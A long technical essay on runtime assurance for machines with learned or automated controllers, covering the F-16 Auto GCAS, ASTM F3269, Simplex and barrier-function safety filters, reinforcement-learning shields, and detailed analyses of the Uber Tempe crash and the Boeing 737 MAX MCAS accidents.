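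The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It releases the controls as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The developers chose a single manoeuvre that they could verify in advance, rather than calculating the best escape for each situation. Pilots knew the manoeuvre from training, which helped them to accept the system.

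In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Two cockpit warnings sounded, which the unconscious student could not hear, before Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, came last because pilots could turn the system off. One told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so and lose the protection altogether. In a 1995 study, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable.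 Based on the results, they classed an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment. Errors in the aircraft's position, the map and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit into that interval, which is about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots.

The requirements also let a pilot interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, switch the system off or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing or in-flight refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Not intervening after a failure makes sense while a healthy pilot is flying. On a driverless machine, the same rule would leave the learned controller unsupervised, so a failed monitor should itself trigger the fallback.

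AFRL recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure in a test programme that ended in 2010, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to test driving gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 560 pull-ups would fail under similar conditions. That is a strong result for a test programme, but far from demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion.

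The latest figures on the system in service come from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s and announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it too (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an apparently older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 crashes. The manufacturer and the Air Force both have an interest in these numbers, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, in a case like the Arizona dive, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

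### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for runtime assurance, F3269. Its first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), set out design and test practices for drones with complex software. A manufacturer could follow them to give an aviation authority evidence that the runtime assurance system kept the drone's flight acceptably safe. A later edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from its title. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional practice of establishing that software is safe before it flies. It also covers off-the-shelf products not developed to aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the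 German Aerospace Center, described the thinking behind the revision.

With runtime assurance, a manufacturer no longer has to verify every layer of a neural network, but must show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery work together. This becomes harder when there are several dangers. The F3269 architecture allows for more than one recovery function, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. If an aircraft must climb to miss a hill and descend to miss another aircraft, the switch needs a rule for choosing between them, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to design that rule as an open research question. Auto ICAS, an integrated system for fighters, combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance so that the software can account for both dangers before selecting a manoeuvre.

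### Trials with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines run by neural networks: a Furuta pendulum, which is a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright, and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they used a Lyapunov function to find an ellipse of recoverable states. They could not write equations for every danger the rover might meet, so they gave it a safety envelope, a set of limits on speed, position and distance from obstacles. In both cases, the fallback prevented failures that the learned component would have caused. The pendulum offers stronger evidence because an envelope alone does not guarantee safety, and its designers must still show that the rover can stop from every state the envelope permits.

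The experiment also dealt with the uneven timing of neural networks. Graphics processors run them quickly on average, but the delays vary widely, and a machine needs a replacement at once if a command misses its deadline. Nesti and colleagues therefore divided one chip into two isolated parts. One ran the networks under Linux. The other, where timing was predictable, ran the monitor and safe controller and handled the sensors and motors. When a network was late, the motors received the safe controller's command. This arrangement enforces a command lifetime and protects the safe controller from a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side. It doesn't protect against a failure of the chip or its power supply, which would disable both controllers.

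Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had two safe controllers. One drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from a wider range of positions, while the other drove at 1.5 metres per second and recovered faster. To find the recoverable set of each, the researchers divided the combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. For each cell and each range of path curvature, they calculated whether the robot would stay within 1 metre of the path and return to the core region. The calculation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. On the pavement, the robot estimated how sharply the path ahead would bend and used only the cells that were safe for those bends. Each lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the control period of 50 milliseconds.

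Before letting a command through, the monitor predicted the robot's position a moment later and checked that at least one safe controller could recover from there. The researchers first tested this in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. A prediction of one control period, 0.05 seconds, was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then used a more realistic simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally the physical robot:

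| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulator (circular path) | Largest deviation, physical robot (circular paths) | Violations of the 1-metre limit, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

With the setting that had worked in every run of the idealised simulation, the physical robot strayed by more than 11 metres. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration, so the robot responded more slowly than assumed in the proof. A longer prediction made up for this, much as a larger t_actuator lengthens the switching distance, but the researchers found the right length by trial and the proof no longer supports it. By the formula used above for Auto GCAS, 70 interventions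 without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 4 per cent.

The second safe controller helped slightly. In the idealised simulation, the pair let the robot drift an average of 44 centimetres from the path before intervening, compared with 41 and 39 for the single controllers. On the physical robot, all three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred with the pair, when the switch went directly to the faster controller. A few extra centimetres of drift seem too small a benefit to justify another way to fail, although the benefit could be larger on a machine whose safe controllers differ more.

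Finally, the researchers had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot round an urban test track. With a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs, and the safe controllers intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The monitor therefore rarely interfered with the network, but without comparable runs with the monitor switched off, it is unclear whether it prevented anything.

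### What the guarantee depends on

In a mathematical model, Simplex guarantees safety under any learned controller. The guarantee holds for a real machine only if the model is accurate, the monitor has the right information about the machine and its surroundings, and a safe controller exists for the situation.

The switching distance cannot protect against an obstacle that the sensors have missed. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so an error in either can cause it to miss a hill. A false reading can also make the safe manoeuvre dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so the system checks its inputs for faults. As the two airline accidents showed, a monitor also needs evidence from an independent source.

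Learned perception makes this problem worse, because the distance to a pedestrian may be the output of a neural network, which leaves a verified monitor working from an unverified number. Some designers therefore apply Simplex to perception as well, using a simpler detector to check the network. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software should output "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that later steps do not rely on a guess as if it were a fact. The monitor can then count unknown road as blocked. If the sensors can confirm only 20 metres of clear road, the car in the earlier example should go no faster than 13.3 metres per second, the speed at which its switching distance is 20 metres.

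A monitor that works as designed can still fail if its model is inaccurate. If the car's monitor switches 24.75 metres from the obstacle on a wet road that halves the braking, the car hits the obstacle at 10.6 metres per second, or 38 kilometres per hour. Designers can protect against this by assuming the worst braking the car might have, but the monitor will then intervene far too early on dry roads. It is better to estimate the road's grip during the trip and adjust the switching distance, provided that the car uses the cautious value whenever the estimate is doubtful.

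Auto GCAS's safe controller has an unusually easy task, because the ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A car that brakes hard on a busy road protects itself from the obstacle ahead but may be hit from behind. Even a parked car can be hit, so no state is permanently safe unless the designer assumes something about how other people drive. A walking robot needs a safe controller that keeps it balanced while it stops. Hobbs and colleagues list several runtime assurance systems for two-legged walking, but nobody has yet established a failure rate for the balancing software of industrial humanoids. Until someone does, designers can also protect people by keeping them out of the robot's reach or by slowing it down.

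## The Tempe crash and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Over the following year, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In all three accidents, the last fallback was human, with one operator in the car and two pilots in each aircraft.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 approached at about 45 miles per hour under the control of Uber's automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them failed. A radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash,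 and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
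| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Tracking software predicts an object's path from its successive positions. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions each time it reclassified an object, which left it with a single point. If the new label was "other", it treated the pedestrian as stationary. If the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted long enough, it predicted that she would continue along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, rather than cross the road.

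The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, so the company knew its cars would encounter them.

The changing labels were evidence that the software had not identified what was ahead, but the car held its speed until near the end, when it slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the classification had already changed twice and the car was 74 metres away. Moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 67 metres. A monitor that slowed the car whenever an object near its lane kept changing class could therefore have prevented the crash without an emergency stop. Such a monitor would also slow the car for some harmless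 objects, so its designers would have to find out how often labels change in ordinary traffic.

### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

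The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (how suddenly the braking changes) greater than 5 metres per second cubed. If the hazard remained after one second, the car would brake up to these limits only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

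The software took 4.4 of the 5.6 available seconds to recognise the emergency, and the delay took one more. That left 0.2 seconds to respond, but the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even with the hardest braking the road allowed.

Removing only the delay would have helped a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have reached the pedestrian's position at more than 30 miles per hour, compared with the actual 39. The main reason is that the jerk limit made the brakes take more than a second to reach full force. Under Uber's later limit of 20 metres per second cubed, the speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour.

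The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are common. It objected that Uber combined the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and had removed other protections. A graded response, in which the car sounded the alert and began to brake moderately while it checked the hazard, would have carried less risk.

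### The disabled brakes and the distracted operator

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

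Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

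Volvo's system would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so earlier detection explains little of the difference. Volvo's system would have braked hard at once, and in most of the simulations this slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path.

With the factory system off, only the operator could override the software. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

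The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's part deserves more weight than that order suggests, because people are known to be bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, the company had cut each car's crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, although reviews in the preceding year had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

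### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with new rules for tracking and braking. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Keeping the positions would have revealed the woman's sideways movement however the software classified her. Earlier positions would not help if the sensors missed a person or detected one too late to determine a direction.

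The company also ended action suppression and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was now testing at up to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those tests are weak evidence of how often the same rules would cause needless hard braking at 45 miles per hour.

Uber now left Volvo's warning and emergency braking systems on as an independent check on its own software. These systems act late by design, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, slightly slower than the test car had been travelling, so they were a last protection and could not replace slowing down earlier. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. On the night of the crash,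 such a system would have raised alarms well before the pedestrian appeared, since the operator had once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road.

When Uber ran the crash data through its newer software, the car in the simulation recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had rewritten the software with this crash in mind, so the result shows that the company fixed a known failure, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar ones.

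### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was not a learned controller, as engineers had written its rules by hand.

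The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, identified several weaknesses in these rules. MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, which issued another command if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilots released them.

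Each command also moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. After several commands, the stabiliser could be so far out of position that the elevators, which pilots move with the control column, could no longer raise the nose.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, mechanics had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, and nobody noticed the error when installing it. Because of a software error, the aircraft's warning that its two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display.

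### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The stabiliser was at 5.6 units for take-off, and lower settings push the nose further down.

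| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor goes wrong and soon reads 74.5°, against 15.3° on the right |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds, and the stabiliser moves from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS starts again; the captain interrupts it and trims back to 2.3 |
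| 05:40:38 | The crew switch off the stabiliser's electric motor |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, which has no effect |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 05:43:11 | With the motor back on, the crew make two short nose-up trim inputs |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS starts a fourth time and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends |

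The recovery procedure required pilots to move two cutout switches, which cut power to the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim switches, so the crew had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after the first MCAS command, when the stabiliser was still far from its normal position. For the next two and a half minutes, they pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The aircraft climbed, but its nose tended to drop when only one pilot was pulling.

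The manual wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases, because the air presses harder on the tail. The FAA later had Boeing test the wheel and found the forces acceptable up to the maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The aircraft had passed that speed by the time the first officer tried the wheel. The crew then restored power, presumably to get the electric trim back, and this also restored MCAS.

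### What the crews knew

Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor pilot training described MCAS. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators concluded nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned. The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser would have stopped MCAS, but the pilots first had to recognise the problem. The faulty sensor also produced false speed and altitude readings on the captain's side and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The Lion Air crew began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never identified the stabiliser as the problem.

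The aircraft's previous crew had encountered the same fault the night before, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose and fix the problem, but one success is weak evidence for that. The crew also did not mention using the cutout switches in their fault report, so the next pilots did not benefit from the earlier crew's experience.

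Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with a revised procedure. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The crew identified the right action within 40 seconds, but too late for it to work as intended.

### Design, crews and airlines

Investigators disagreed about how much the design was to blame. Ethiopian investigators found that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2023) later objected to several findings and repeated that the report paid too little attention to human performance. France's accident investigators also questioned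 the findings, according to Key.Aero.

Both sides had some connection to the parties involved. Ethiopian Airlines gave technical advice to the Ethiopian investigation, and the NTSB represented the country where the aircraft was designed and built.

The aircraft's speed shows why the causes are hard to separate. The engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight, and reducing thrust would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. That supports the NTSB's case for examining the crew's actions. But the false sensor reading had stopped the flight management computer from sending valid commands to the autothrottle, and the pilots received no explicit alert about this.

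The Indonesian report on Lion Air combined the two views. It listed nine contributing factors. According to the summary in Molloy (2019), *Lion Air Flight 610*, it concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash also required other failures, including faults in maintenance and training. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the report confirmed both an unsafe design and inadequate oversight by the regulator.

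Better maintenance or a different crew response might have prevented either crash. Regardless of who was to blame, the record reflects badly on the design of the fallback, because only one of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced the fault landed safely.

### The warning signs in both cases

Each of the main facts corresponds to one of the three warning signs:

| Case | Fact | Warning sign |
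|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The car held its speed while the pedestrian's classification kept changing | Command persists after confidence falls |
| Tempe | The software discarded her earlier positions and kept its planned path | Command persists after confidence falls |
| Tempe | The software delayed emergency braking by a second | Command persists after confidence falls |
| Tempe | Volvo's emergency braking was off | Missing override path |
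| Tempe | The operator was watching a phone | Missing override path |
| 737 MAX | MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | Dependence on one sensor |
| 737 MAX | The warning of a sensor disagreement did not work on some aircraft | Dependence on one sensor |
| 737 MAX | MCAS repeated its command after each correction | Command persists after confidence falls |
| 737 MAX | Repeated commands could overpower the control column | Missing override path |
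| 737 MAX | The cutout switches also disabled electric trim | Missing override path |
| 737 MAX | Manuals and training left out MCAS | Missing override path |

The Tempe crash does not fit the first warning sign, because three kinds of sensor were working. MCAS had no confidence score that could fall, but the two sensors on the Ethiopian aircraft differed by 59 degrees, which was a good reason for doubt, and the software did not use that difference. A command lifetime alone would not have been enough because the false readings kept arriving, as they did on Turkish Airlines 1951.

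### The MAX repairs as monitoring rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed when MCAS could act and how far it could move the stabiliser.

MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The errors on both accident flights were several times larger, so the check would have blocked every false activation. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft can switch MCAS off and continue without it because the system matters only in unusual manoeuvres.

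The comparison would miss an error of less than 5.5 degrees, or a common-cause failure that shifted both sensors by a similar amount. It also would not prevent the other effects of a bad sensor. The Ethiopian crew would still have had a shaking control column and false speed readings. The autopilot had also lowered the nose in response to a false minimum speed before MCAS became active.

MCAS can now issue only one command each time the measured angle of attack rises above the threshold, and using the trim switches no longer resets MCAS. If a pilot interrupts the command, MCAS can later complete only what remains of it. The angle must then fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again. Even without the other changes, this rule would let a pilot trim the aircraft back to normal without triggering another nose-down command.

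The new software also activates only if the angle rises from low to high after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the sensor had been stuck high since shortly after take-off, so this condition would have blocked even the first command. A sensor that failed later, with the flaps already up, could still cause one full activation if the comparison did not catch it. A reading that swung back and forth across the threshold could look like a series of separate events, so Boeing added a filter for oscillating signals. The spikes on Qantas 72 show why such a filter is useful.

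MCAS must now stop before it moves the stabiliser to a position that the pilot cannot counter with the control column. This limit works whatever causes the false command, even if two sensors are wrong in the same way. According to Boeing, pilots can always override MCAS with the column alone. On the Ethiopian flight, the limit should have kept the final command from overpowering the crew. However, it does not detect faults, so pilots may still have to pull against an unwanted command until they correct the trim. It also depends on Boeing having correctly calculated how much control the elevators provide at each speed.

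The FAA's review also found that an extremely unlikely computer fault could move the stabiliser without any sensor error. Boeing added a monitor that compares the trim commands of the two flight control computers and blocks a false command. The monitor detects a fault in one computer, but not a programming error that both share.

These changes reflect a stricter rule for using people as a fallback. The FAA now required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Pilots still received new training and eight new or revised procedures, and Boeing made the sensor-disagreement warning work on every MAX. Airlines also had to test both angle-of-attack sensors before each aircraft returned to service. This test can detect a miscalibrated sensor like Lion Air's, but not one that a bird breaks after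 take-off.

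## Filters and shields that correct unsafe commands, 2017 to 2026

A safety filter leaves a learned controller in place but limits its commands, much as Boeing did with MCAS after the 737 MAX crashes. The filter changes an unsafe command just enough to keep the machine safe, whereas a Simplex switch replaces it. If the delivery robot's planning software commands 1.5 metres per second and anything above 1.2 is unsafe, the filter sends 1.2 to the motors.

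### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which condenses the machine's state into one number. The number is positive in safe states, zero at their edge and negative beyond it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, gave the rule that most later work follows. In its simplest form, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

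dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If h starts above zero, it can therefore approach zero but never fall below it.

Ames and colleagues chose this form over an older rule, that h must never decrease, because that rule would hardly let a car approach an obstacle. They also avoided a rule that applies only at the edge, where h = 0, because it leaves the controller free until the last moment and then changes the command abruptly. This can make the command chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

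In each control cycle, the filter takes the learned controller's proposal, u_des, and looks for the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the actuators

If the proposed command already meets both conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the nearest command that meets them. Engineers call this type of problem a quadratic program, and small ones are quick to solve.

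### Braking earlier than a switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, and its brakes can deliver at most 6 metres per second squared. A natural choice for h is the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = s − v²/(2a) = 30 − 18.75 = 11.25 metres

The gap s shrinks at speed v, while braking at a rate b reduces v, so dh/dt = −v + vb/a. Putting this into the rule and solving for b gives

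b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, the car must brake at 6 × (1 − 11.25/15) = 1.5 metres per second squared or more. The filter leaves the learned controller's command unchanged if it is to brake at 2, but replaces a command to hold speed with braking at 1.5. A pure switch would not intervene yet, since its switching distance at this speed was 24.75 metres even with delays included.

If the learned controller keeps asking for a constant speed, the required braking rises to about 3.9 metres per second squared after one second and 4.8 after two. The passengers feel a gradual stop instead of a sudden one. The choice of α determines how early it begins:

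| α (per second) | Gap at which braking becomes compulsory at 15 m/s | Required braking at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.75 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 33.75 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 26.25 m | None |

A large α makes the filter behave more like a switch, with little interference and then hard braking.

These figures assume that the brakes respond at once. A filter, like a switch, must also allow for the distance covered during delays. Subtracting the distance covered in the 0.4 seconds of delay described earlier reduces h to 5.25 metres and raises the required braking at 30 metres to about 3.4 metres per second squared.

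### A racing drone at 104 kilometres per hour

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle must not cross. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) used a filter to enforce one on a drone flown by a human pilot, who served as the unverified controller. The drone carried a 10-gram microcontroller, and solving the full optimisation for such a fast machine would have required a desktop-class processor, so they simplified the filter.

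In each cycle, the microcontroller simulated a backup controller that would bring the drone to a stop, and took the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. It then blended two commands:

command = λ × pilot's command + (1 − λ) × backup command

Far from the fence, λ was close to 1 and the pilot had full control. λ fell towards 0 as h did. If the drone was too close to the fence, the backup controller also steered it away, because stopping at the boundary would have left the pilot stuck there.

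In one test, the pilot flew the drone at a fence 40 metres from the starting point and reached 104 kilometres per hour. The drone began to brake 15 metres before the fence and stopped 1.7 metres short of it, although the pilot was still trying to fly through it. It decelerated at an average of about three times gravity. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres per hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. The filter ran 400 times a second, and each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds.

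The drone also stayed inside the fence on four plotted flights with two to four approaches each. Even success on the maximum of 16 approaches would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 17 per cent. The close match between simulation and flight is better evidence, since the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot failed when its wheels slipped and its model became inaccurate.

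### Enforcers and late commands

An enforcer is a small, verified component that checks each output and replaces unsafe ones. It is easier to verify than a filter because it need not search for the nearest safe command. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes an enforcer that keeps a drone inside a rectangular geofence. It intervenes when the distance to the fence is no more than δ_B + δ_P, where δ_B is how far the drone can drift before it responds to a correction and δ_P is how far it can fly between checks. The enforcer then replaces the drone's heading with one that points away from the nearest side. If the drone flies at 5 metres per second, can drift up to 3 metres and is checked every 0.1 seconds, the enforcer must act when the drone is within 3.5 metres of the fence.

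This protects against a wrong command, but the software might also freeze and send no command. De Niza and colleagues therefore added a temporal enforcer. The operating system gives the control software a fixed allowance of processor time in each period and keeps a little in reserve. If the software uses up its allowance without producing a command, the temporal enforcer runs in the reserved time and makes the drone hover.

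They tested both enforcers indoors on a small drone that a person flew with a game controller, while six cameras tracked its position. The geofence check sometimes ran late because it used a general-purpose logic solver whose running time they could not bound. When that happened, the temporal enforcer took over and the drone stayed inside the fence. They did not publish how many flights they ran or how often the enforcers intervened, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

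The delayed command may arrive after the drone has started to hover. De Niza and colleagues let the designer decide whether to use it. The designer can decide by giving each command a lifetime, because a command calculated from expired sensor data should never reach the motors.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, and some of those actions may be dangerous. A shield removes the dangerous ones from the software's options, both during training and afterwards.

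In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out.

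A program builds the shield by treating the rules as a game between the controller and the environment. It starts from the states that break a rule and works backwards, marking every state from which the environment could cause a violation whatever the controller does. The remaining states serve the same purpose as the recoverable set. The tank's game has 602 states. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out, so a simple alarm at 99 litres would be too late. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

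A shield can go before the learning software and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. It can instead go after the software, where it checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one if necessary, so this placement also works on a controller that has finished training.

In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield, which took two seconds to generate, received a warning whenever a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. The simulation was simple, with fixed walls and exact positions.

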